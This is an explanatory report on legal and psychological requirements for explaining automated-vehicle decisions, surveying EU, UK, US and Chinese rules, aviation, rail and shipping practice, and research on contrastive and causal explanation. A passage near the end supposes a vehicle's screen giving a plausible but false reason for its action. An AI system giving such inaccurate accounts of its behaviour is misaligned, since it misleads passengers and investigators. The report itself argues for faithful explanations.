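The Commission amended the rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Until then, manufacturers using the special scheme for driverless vehicles could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type in the EU each year. The amendment makes unlimited registrations possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h, but keeps the limit for taxis. It also requires an operating manual for valet parking that assigns every role needed for safe operation and sets out what to do in unexpected incidents. The manual gives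 operators procedures but does not explain why a car acted as it did.

The new parking tests judge only the car's behaviour. Testers put the "smallest relevant object" (the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect) in the car's path. The car must stop, then drive on when they remove the object. None of the collision-avoidance tests checks whether the car would also stop for a plastic bag, although a general requirement to avoid harming traffic flow might cover this.

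An authority that wants more could also use national law, because the EU's 2022 Regulation leaves member states the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. A country could therefore attach a reporting duty to a taxi company's operating permit, as long as this did not conflict with other EU law. For instance, it could require an account of every needless stop that led to a collision. This duty would also apply to the operator, who may not be the manufacturer.

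### Why the AI Act mostly stops short of vehicles

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 do not apply directly to an AI that drives a taxi. The reasoning takes four steps.

1. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I, and if those laws require a third party to assess the product. Type approval is such an assessment. In Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, lawyers accordingly expect many AI systems in vehicles to count as high-risk.
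2. Annex I has two sections. Section A contains laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B contains, among others, the two main laws on vehicle type approval, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144.
3. Article 2(2) provides that for high-risk systems in Section B products, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply, plus Article 57 on regulatory sandboxes under certain conditions. Article 13, on transparency, is not on that list, and neither are the duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.
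4. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sectoral laws. Article 109 adds a sentence to Regulation 2019/2144, under which the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes implementing rules about AI safety components in automated vehicles. Those requirements include Article 13.

The taxi's planner is therefore classified as high-risk but exempt from most of the requirements that normally apply to high-risk systems. The Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426 under the same article of Regulation 2019/2144 that Article 109 amends, so future versions of Regulation 2022/1426 are an obvious place for the Act's transparency requirements to appear. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, also expects new duties to come from the Act together with forthcoming rules for the car industry. However, the Commission only has to "take into account" the Act's requirements,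 which leaves it a lot of freedom. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment, which came after the AI Act had become law, do not mention AI.

The passenger would gain little even if the Commission copied Article 13 word for word. The article requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and foreseeable risks. The deployer of a taxi's driving system would normally be the company that runs the service. A person's right to an explanation of an individual decision comes from Article 86, which applies to systems listed in a different annex, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

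The EU also revised the AI Act in 2026. *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, a page by Modulos, which sells compliance software, refers to an Article 6(1a) that excludes assistance features with no safety role from the high-risk class. A planner has a safety role, so this exclusion would not affect the taxi. The taxi's position would change completely if Article 2(2) changed or the vehicle laws moved from Section B to Section A. Anyone who relies on the four steps should check those two places in the current consolidated text.

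Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that some of the duties on carmakers also apply, at least indirectly, to service providers in a development project. An authority should therefore find out early whether the applicant can obtain the training data and logs of a network that another firm built.

### Britain, the United States and China

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. Like the UN benchmark, this sets a standard for how vehicles behave. The Act leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation, and the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

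The British Act is stronger on what happens after an incident. A company commits an offence if it withholds required safety information or gives false information. The government can appoint inspectors with powers to obtain evidence, who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame. After the taxi's stop, an inspector could look for the cause even if the manufacturer had never produced an explanation, but the Act does not guarantee that the system was built so that she could find it.

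US federal law has no approval stage at which an authority could require an explanation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. NHTSA instead collects crash reports. According to an NHTSA notice, the agency asked in 2026 to renew this scheme for three years, with lighter requirements and a sharper focus on safety-critical information. A company that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles and describe the defect and the risk. For the taxi, that description could become the closest thing in federal law to a compulsory explanation, but only after someone had concluded that needless braking was a defect.

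NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish the guidance chapter by chapter. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance, the human-machine interface, behaviour after a crash, and data capture and reporting. Explainability is not a separate topic. NHTSA could also use GTR No. 26 as a framework for binding rules. In January 2026 it invited comments on the draft GTR, including on whether the text conflicts with existing US standards.

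Public access to safety reports also differs between Europe and the US. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complains in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that European manufacturers report system failures and near-collisions to the approval authorities, but researchers and the public cannot see the reports. Its complaint concerns Level 2 systems, in which a driver remains responsible. US crash reports on automated vehicles are open enough for outsiders to check Waymo's figures against them. Independent researchers can therefore have more to work with in the US, although its approval rules are weaker.

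China has gone further than the other two in writing binding technical rules. Its mandatory national standard GB 44721:2026 covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person responsible for taking over from a Level 3 system doesn't, the vehicle must bring itself to a state of minimal risk and be able to change lanes to do so. China's representative told GRVA in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. This suggests that the rules combine a safety case with more fixed requirements on behaviour. Such requirements are easier to test than a general claim of safety, but testing them gives no more information about why a network acts as it does.

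The table compares the instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal position | Main duties | Reasons for a single driving decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Likely in force from 30 January 2027 | Design documents and evidence of safe behaviour, through a safety case | Absent from the official outline |
| GTR No. 26 | Template for national rules | As above | Absent from the official outline |
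| WP.29/1182 | Recommendations | Validation before deployment | Absent from the main recommendations |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Design documents, tests, evidence of safe behaviour | Not among the listed documents on design and safety concept |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles | Information for deployers | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 | Safe and legal driving, safety information | Inspectors may look for them after an incident |
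| US federal practice | No safety rule specific to automated driving | Crash reports, recalls | Only as part of describing a defect |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 | Required behaviour, including fallback | None reported |

### Amendments that would require reasons

WP.29's experts have already begun a second phase of work on Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26. They expect at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some of the proposals submitted in autumn 2026 would add provisions on explanations.

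Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council propose a small duty to give reasons. If a Level 3 car begins handing control back to its user but stops because the user is not properly engaged, the system would have to tell the user promptly that the handover has ended and why. This explains a single decision to a person who can act on it within seconds. The explanation is also fairly easy to provide, because engineers wrote down the condition that ends the handover, and a tester can check whether the message matches it.

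In an October 2026 paper on the harder case of end-to-end systems, Japan accepts that these systems may respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that people can see little of how such a system decides, that they may struggle to reproduce what it did, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the group identify the issues and discuss whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements before drafting amendments. Reproducibility may be the best place to start, because an authority can test it without first agreeing on what counts as an explanation. The authority can ask the company to replay the taxi's recorded sensor data and see whether the software brakes again.

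The Netherlands prefers to regulate the organisation. Its proposed AI management system would cover data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring, and would avoid product-specific AI tests and renewed approval of model updates. This would suit a company that updates its network every few weeks. But it is hard to reconcile with the recommendation in WP.29/1182 that significant changes to certified functions should be submitted for certification again, unless the management system can reliably identify significant changes. If the network is opaque, it is difficult to know whether a change is significant before testing the network.

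British officials have examined whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from any vehicle. They cite independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as advantages, but warn that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If the taxi's operator, its manufacturer and the developer of its driving software were three different firms, an explanation requirement would have to name the firm that holds the logs and the model, and oblige it to answer.

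## Finding what aviation, rail and shipping rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has gone much further than the road authorities. It has drafted 19 explainability objectives and has already asked some applicants to meet an earlier version. International rail and shipping rules contain no binding equivalent.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA set out the objectives in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. How much explanation a user needs depends on how much authority the system has.

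| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | Display that picks out nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing practice |
| 1B | The person, with suggested options | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | Both, with a fixed division of tasks and human oversight | Automatic set-up of a landing approach | Enough to cooperate |
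| 2B | Both, revising the division as they go, with human oversight | "Virtual co-pilot" | Enough to discuss and agree |
| 3A | The system, though a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override when needed |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

EASA's level numbers do not match SAE International's driving levels. The driverless taxi is at SAE Level 4, but it would be at EASA Level 3A if a remote operator could override it and 3B if nobody could. EASA defines users as people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, so the taxi's passenger isn't one. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level.

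EASA also limits where AI can be used. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E, based on how much harm its failure could do. At first, EASA will accept AI components only below the two strictest levels, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. A planner that could steer a taxi into a pedestrian would probably belong in one of those two, so the objectives will apply first to less critical work than driving a taxi.

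### Explanations for engineers and explanations for crews

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. The ISO definition does not mention timing, which is a large part of the difference between EASA's two kinds of explanation.

The first kind is for developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want to know in detail how the model works and usually have days or months to study it. An applicant has to list these people and their expertise, establish what each group needs explained, and document the methods for explaining it. At a minimum, the explanations should help to link inputs to outputs, reveal leftover bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour.

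Several objectives for this audience require something simpler than an explanation. The system must indicate how confident it is in its output, check that its inputs are still within its operational design domain, and make the results available for recording. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and the applicant must supply the tools to read the data. The taxi's record would include the mistaken "pedestrian" label but not the reason for it. EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to open the "black box" completely, and has separate guidance on reducing the remaining risk.

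The second kind, operational explanation, is for people using the system at work, who need less detail but need it at the right moment. For instance, EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. Pilots already follow instructions from collision-avoidance systems to climb or descend without a detailed explanation of the calculation.

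### What an applicant would have to supply

Objective EXP-12 requires an explanation that lets its receiver judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. Take an invented case based on EASA's Level 1B example. A passenger falls ill, and an assistant advises the pilots to divert to airport B, although airport A is closer. To meet EXP-12 and the objectives around it, the manufacturer would need to supply roughly the following:

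1. **A statement of need.** The manufacturer lists the outputs that matter to the pilots' task and says what needs explaining about each. The choice of airport clearly does, since the pilots have to accept or reject it.
2. **The content.** EASA suggests the system's goal, the facts it considered, its trade-offs and its data sources. The display might state that B is eight minutes further away, but that the crosswind at A is close to the aircraft's limit, according to a report from 14:20.
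3. **The timing and level of detail.** The pilots might see one line with the advice and get the rest on request.
4. **Evidence that pilots can use it.** EASA does not prescribe a test for this. The manufacturer could run simulator trials in which the assistant sometimes gives bad advice, perhaps because of an outdated weather report, and count how often pilots notice with and without the explanation.
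5. **Evidence that it is valid.** This comes from a separate objective, EXP-17, which requires the applicant to ensure the validity of each explanation.

EXP-17 comes closest of the operational objectives to requiring faithfulness, but EASA offers no anticipated means of complying with it. Suppose the assistant chose B mainly because crews in its training data usually went there. Its message about the crosswind would then be clear but would misstate the main reason for the advice. The manufacturer could detect this by changing the crosswind in the input and checking whether the advice changes. Anyone borrowing EASA's text for cars should add such a test.

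### From guidance to rules

The concept paper isn't binding, but EASA has used it in certification. In April 2022, after an applicant proposed to build a neural network into an aircraft system, EASA issued a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature that the ordinary specifications do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) states that the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability, and asks applicants to show that they meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. An authority that wants to require explanations before general rules exist could copy this approach.

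EASA began turning the guidance into general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's consultation page, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As with cars, those requirements apply to aviation only through the sector's own rules, but EASA has at least drafted specifications for aviation.

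The proposal covers AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). It creates a general framework but leaves the link to existing aviation regulations to a second proposal, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Until that link exists, applicants cannot tell from the specifications alone which ones will apply to a given product. AIN reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but the list of recent work that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September does not include it.

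EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It is therefore more relevant to driverless taxis than the second issue, which covered only Levels 1 and 2.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from its existing aviation rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, mentions explainability only as a research topic. It treats problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human-factors problems, unless AI creates a risk that other automation does not. Pilots still need a solid understanding of how a system operates and malfunctions, but the FAA expects existing design principles and training to largely provide it.

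EASA also relies on existing cockpit rules at Level 1A, so the two agencies disagree mainly about systems that suggest, negotiate or act. EASA uses a "virtual co-pilot" as an example and expects it to discuss strategy with the human pilot. The FAA insists that AI cannot be a co-pilot, because treating it as one blurs who is responsible and suggests that it will fail as a human would. The FAA's objection is reasonable, since a fluent argument for a diversion could persuade pilots without giving them a better way to check the system's advice.

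Conventional aviation methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, a long-standing requirement that the FAA acknowledges is hard to meet with AI. Engineers trace each low-level software requirement to a higher-level one and justify the link, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement such as "detect the runway". The FAA proposes remedies including stress testing, monitoring during operation, and black-box validation where that is adequate. It wants companies to gain experience on low-risk systems first. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 journal article, likewise finds existing aviation software standards insufficient for AI.

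*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Trains

European rail rules do not explicitly require explanations of a learned model's decisions. The software standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, prescribes stricter development methods for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Developers document requirements, design and tests so that an assessor can follow them. This works well for signalling logic that engineers write by hand, but a neural network that detects people on the track raises the traceability problem that the FAA describes. EN 50128 advised against using AI to correct faults at any of its four safety integrity levels.

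Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, mostly without needing to recognise people on the track, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off it. A driverless train on an open line does need to recognise them. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train that uses AI to detect obstacles.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) makes a statistical safety argument that does not require anyone to explain a detection. GoA 4 means that no staff need to be on board. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska combined three independent detection modules with a voter, estimated how often each part would fail, and calculated the hazard rate of the whole system. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the rate was acceptable for some uses.

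The statistical safety argument assumes that the modules fail independently. If each of three modules misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, all three will miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If one miss in every hundred has a cause that affects all three, such as dense fog, they will all miss the same obstacle at least once in 100,000 cases. An explanation of what each module responds to could help an assessor test the assumption of independence by finding shared causes.

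### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026. The non-mandatory code has been in force since 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). It applies to cargo ships and sets goals for safety, security and environmental protection. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* describes these goals as the level expected of a conventional ship. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that an advanced draft covered remotely operated and autonomous ships even when they had crew on board.

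The Code is voluntary, so an authority cannot use it to demand an explanation unless a country writes such a duty into its own law. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Before adopting it, the IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code.

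The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when ashore, as PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports. A master who cannot see what is happening could hardly exercise that responsibility. Ships under the Code must also comply with the IMO's mandatory instruments. The 1972 international collision regulations already set a standard for what those in charge must be able to perceive. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means, sufficient for a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

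For a remote operator, this implies having camera images, sound from around the ship, radar, and the positions and movements of other vessels. She would also need to know when a camera had failed or the link was delayed, since an old image can look like a current one. Rule 5 does not require the navigation software to explain its chosen course, though an operator who has to approve a manoeuvre would benefit from knowing which vessel it is meant to avoid.

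### What would carry over to cars

The practices in these sectors depend on conditions that roads only partly share.

| Condition | Aviation | Rail | Shipping | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could act on an explanation | Pilots and controllers | Drivers and control-room staff | Master, crew and remote operators | Remote operator, if there is one |
| What keeps traffic apart | Controllers, in controlled airspace | Signalling | Mostly the ships themselves | Mostly the vehicle itself |
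| Typical time to decide | Seconds to many minutes | Seconds to brake, longer before restarting | Often minutes | About a second to brake, longer before restarting |
| Independent safety investigation | Established for serious accidents | Established for serious accidents in the EU | Established for very serious casualties | Depends on the country |

EASA relies partly on training to make systems explainable. Pilots who have learned how a system works can interpret its behaviour without a message each time, which EASA calls "latent explainability". A taxi company can train its remote operators in the same way and test them, but its passengers get no such training, and neither do most people who buy a car with driver assistance. Manufacturers would have to design explanations that these people can understand without reading the manual.

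Controlled traffic makes it easier to describe the conditions in which a system should work. A taxi meets more kinds of objects than a train on a fenced line, so a check that its inputs are within the operational design domain is harder to build and more likely to miss something. The requirement is still worth copying. A bag in the road may be well within the domain while the software's confidence in the bag's label is low, and a confidence monitor could then flag the stop for review.

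An authority cannot copy EASA's advance explanations for emergency braking because the decision times are too different. But after braking, the taxi stood still for nine seconds, long enough for a remote operator to look at the camera image, read "pedestrian, 62 per cent" and tell the taxi to proceed. An authority could therefore exempt the braking from any requirement to give explanations in real time, but require one whenever a stationary vehicle requests human assistance.

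EASA's recording objective needs the least change, because it requires a usable record of inputs and outputs from any system, however opaque. In aviation, official investigators use such records to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. Britain's planned inspectors for automated vehicles would have a similar role. In a country without such inspectors, the company might be the only party with both the data and the expertise to interpret it, so the authority would also have to name an independent body with a right to the recording and the tools to read it.

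## Working out who needs which explanation

EASA expects an applicant to list the people who need an explanation and establish what each group needs explained. Road-vehicle rules have no such step, so an authority has to do this itself. It can start from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

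He came to four main conclusions. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do. Explanation is also social, because the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to know already.

A lane change simulated in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference these findings make. An automated car is going straight on at a junction. Another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. The automated car moves into the left lane.

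### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact, and the alternative that the questioner had in mind the foil. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", so a different foil needs a different answer:

- Why did the car change lanes rather than slow down? Staying behind the other car would have made the journey longer.
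- Why did it change lanes then, and not ten seconds earlier? The other car hadn't cut in yet.
- Why did it pass on the left rather than the right? "The car ahead was slow" is true but useless here, because it is an equally good reason to pass on the right.
- Why did this car move over when the automated car behind it stayed in lane? Perhaps the one behind was turning right as well.

Lipton argued that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than plain ones because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises his point, the explainer only needs to understand the difference between the two cases. He also thought that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, or the difference won't stand out. An engineer will therefore learn more by comparing the lane change with a nearly identical scene in which the car stayed in its lane than with a random stretch of motorway.

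People often ask "why did it do that?" without stating the foil. Miller notes that treating the foil as "not doing that" doesn't help, because a full answer would then have to include every cause. People usually ask about things they didn't expect, so a designer can guess that the foil is whatever the passenger expected, which here is probably staying in lane. A screen could also offer two or three likely questions and let the passenger choose.

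The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that not all such questions are contrastive, because some people want to know how a fact came about and need an unbroken chain of causes. A crash investigator often needs this kind of explanation, since she doesn't know at first which alternative matters. A record that covered only the difference between changing lanes and slowing down might omit what she is looking for.

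### Choosing among the causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl worked out a formal definition of what it means for one event to have caused another. They describe a situation with variables and equations. For the lane change, let *S* = 1 if the car ahead is slow, *G* = 1 if there is a gap in the left lane, and *L* = 1 if the automated car changes lanes. Suppose it changes lanes only when both conditions hold:

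*L* = *S* and *G*

In Miller's informal version of the definition, a set of events caused the lane change if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the lane change really happened.
2. With some other values for those events, the lane change would not have happened.
3. The set contains nothing superfluous.

The slow car meets the definition of a cause because it was there, the automated car would have stayed in lane without it, and a single event can't be reduced any further. The gap meets the definition for the same reasons. The definition therefore identifies both as causes but doesn't help in deciding which to mention.

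It becomes more useful when there are two sufficient reasons. Suppose that the route also required the left lane soon (*R* = 1), so that

*L* = *G* and (*S* or *R*)

If testers delete the slow car from the scene, the automated car still changes lanes because of its route. They might conclude that its explanation, "I moved over because the car ahead was slow", was false. Under the definition, however, the slow car and the route together are a cause. Neither meets the second condition alone, but changing both would have kept the automated car in its lane. Testers who check explanations by deleting one object at a time should therefore also delete objects in combination.

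*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) applies such a structural model to driving, combining it with learned estimates of each vehicle's objectives. Gyevnar and colleagues object that it is hard to include every relevant factor in traffic, that the models can become too large to handle, and that they may need frequent recomputing as the situation changes. Gyevnar's team instead simulates many alternative versions of the scene and looks for factors that correlate with the lane change.

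Once the causes are known, somebody still has to choose between them. The psychologist Denis Hilton distinguished two ways people do this. They discount a possible cause when another one becomes more likely. A passenger may think the car is moving left because it will turn left, and drop the idea when she sees that the route goes straight on. They also push into the background real causes that don't help answer the question. The gap in the left lane was necessary for the lane change, but if it had been there for a minute, it doesn't explain why the car moved at that moment.

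Hilton treated explanation as a kind of conversation, in which a good answer is true, relevant, and no longer than the listener needs. If the passenger watched the other car cut in, she only needs to be told that it is about to turn right. If she was reading, she also needs to be told that it cut in. An engineer reading the log a week later needs both facts and the size of the gap, since she may be checking whether it was big enough.

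The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has found that people consider an explanation more believable and more valuable if it names fewer causes or accounts for more observations. "The car ahead is turning right" gives a single cause that explains both why that car slowed down and why the automated car went round it. This preference is convenient for designers, who have little room on a screen, but people can believe a simple explanation even when the real causes were complicated.

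Miller concludes that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless a causal explanation of the generalisation comes with it. A passenger told that "cars running this software change lanes in 83 per cent of such situations" would still ask why they do. But a remote operator looking at "pedestrian, 62 per cent" uses the number to decide how far to trust the label, and it would be a mistake to remove it because passengers dislike statistics. Miller's review covers everyday explanations of particular events, so it is a better guide to passengers than to engineers or approval authorities.

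### Reasons, purposes and cars

In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities, so people will probably describe cars that way too.

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people explain intentional behaviour. He separates an actor's reasons, meaning the desires and beliefs on which they acted, from two other things: the background that led to those reasons, and the factors that allowed the action to succeed. For unintentional behaviour, people give plain causes. All four can apply to a car that crosses a lane marking:

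| Type of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | It was trying to save time and predicted that the car ahead would keep slowing down. |
| Background to the reason | The company set the planner to put a lot of weight on journey time. |
| Enabling factor | There was a gap in the left lane. |
| Plain cause | The camera misread a worn lane marking, so the car drifted across. |

The second row matters most to an approval authority, because the same weighting affects every lane change by every car running that software. The last row shows how an explanation in terms of purpose can be false, because a car that drifted left had no purpose in doing so.

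For the simulated lane change, Gyevnar and colleagues used a planner that scores possible paths on measures such as journey time, acceleration and collisions. Their method's explanation, that changing lanes would "decrease the time to reach the goal", referred to one of those scores, so the stated purpose was part of how the planner decided. A network trained only to imitate human drivers may have no separate score for journey time. "To save time" might still be a fair description of how the network behaves, but it would take some evidence to show that it also describes how the network decides.

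Do people actually want to hear about purposes? Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested this in two stages. First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic from above and explained what a blue car was doing. There were 14 scenes, and each person saw seven. Half of them read that it was a self-driving car, and half read only that it was a car. For every scene, they wrote four answers:

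- a description of what the car did
- why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (purpose)
- how the scene influenced it (mechanism)
- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual)

In the second stage, another 382 people rated 986 of these answers, leaving out the descriptions. Each answer received about five ratings.

Raters preferred explanations that gave purposes or mechanisms to counterfactual ones. The average advantage was small (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model), but it remained after controlling for the length and complexity of the answers. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an answer seemed to be about the car's goals, whichever question the writer had been answering. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped at a crossing. An answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians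 safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. Whether the writer thought a human or a computer was driving made no detectable difference.

This result doesn't count against contrastive explanation. The purpose question asked why the car did one thing rather than another, so the favourite answers were replies to a contrastive question. The less popular answers described how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. Earlier studies found that people preferred such counterfactuals to plain causes, but those studies used much simpler systems, such as a program that decides whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. "With two fewer drinks you would have been under the limit" explains nearly everything about a simple rule, while a similar sentence about a busy junction explains much less.

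The results also complicate the advice to be brief, because longer answers and answers that mentioned more causes scored higher. Lombrozo's finding that people prefer fewer causes applies to rival accounts of the same facts, whereas many of the short answers here were probably written with little effort. A designer therefore can't assume that people will like the shortest message best. How long a message can be depends mainly on how much time people have to read it.

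Most answers (73 per cent) also combined at least two types. A natural message for the passenger would do the same, for example "Moving left to save time, because the car ahead is turning right".

### When people prefer a false explanation

None of the raters could check whether an answer was true, because the blue car was an animation with no driving software behind its decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether explanations about purpose help people predict what a vehicle will do. They also warn that a company could use such language after a crash to direct attention away from its engineers, since a sentence like "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" makes the car sound responsible.

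Their earlier study has a related weakness, because it measured how much people trusted automated vehicles but not whether that trust matched the vehicles' reliability. In the study, 200 people rated explanations from the automatic method alongside the best ones that other people had written. They rated the automatic explanations at least as highly, and people who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust in the vehicles. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) later used a language model to judge the explanations from its method, so its scores are even weaker evidence about people.

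Some researchers accept that an explanation may satisfy people without being true. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that, if psychology sets the standard, an explanation might only have to satisfy its recipient. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get somebody to act in a positive way. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) would require explanations used in investigations and legal compliance to give the true reason. For an ordinary user of a service robot, they think a plausible explanation may be better, as long as it matches the behaviour the user is likely to see.

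A passenger who only wants to know whether to stay in the car doesn't need a full causal history. But plausible falsehoods are riskier in a vehicle than in a service robot. Suppose the lane change was really a drift caused by a worn marking, but the screen displayed "Moving left to pass a slower car". The passenger would feel reassured and have no reason to report a fault. If she later had to supervise a car with the same software from the driver's seat, her mental model of how it works would be wrong in a way that could hurt her. Sheh and Monteath themselves point out that a user may be unable to tell which type of explanation she is getting.

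A faithful explanation is correct, meaning everything it mentions influenced the decision, and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing important. An authority can relax completeness for passengers, since people expect explanations to be selective, but it should require correctness for everybody. If the company can't find out the true reason, the screen can show what the car is doing ("Changing lanes") without giving a reason.

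### Seven audiences

Several groups have tried to list who needs explanations of automated vehicles. Omeiza and Kunze's *Explainability*, guidance published by the University of York, draws on the SAX project on explainable vehicles and sorts people into three classes. Class A contains end users, including passengers, "auxiliary drivers" who can take part in the driving, pedestrians and other road users. Class B contains developers and technicians, and Class C contains regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers.

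The list is a good start, but its classes are too broad for writing requirements. Unlike a pedestrian, a passenger can ask questions through a screen. A regulator needs to know how the vehicle behaves in general before approving it, while an investigator needs to know what it did in a particular incident. Remote operators have no entry of their own, although the guidance mentions a control centre that could receive an alarm when a vehicle's estimate of its own position becomes unreliable.

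IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from an international engineering body, takes another approach. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and incident investigators. For users, the levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documentation of how the system generally behaves |
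| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

Because the groups have separate scales, an authority can demand a lot for investigators and little for passengers. The levels are also concrete enough to check, for example by looking for a button that explains the last manoeuvre. But a higher level isn't always better, because continuous explanation could irritate a passenger on a daily commute and distract a driver who should be watching the road. The authority also has to add its own test of whether the explanations are correct.

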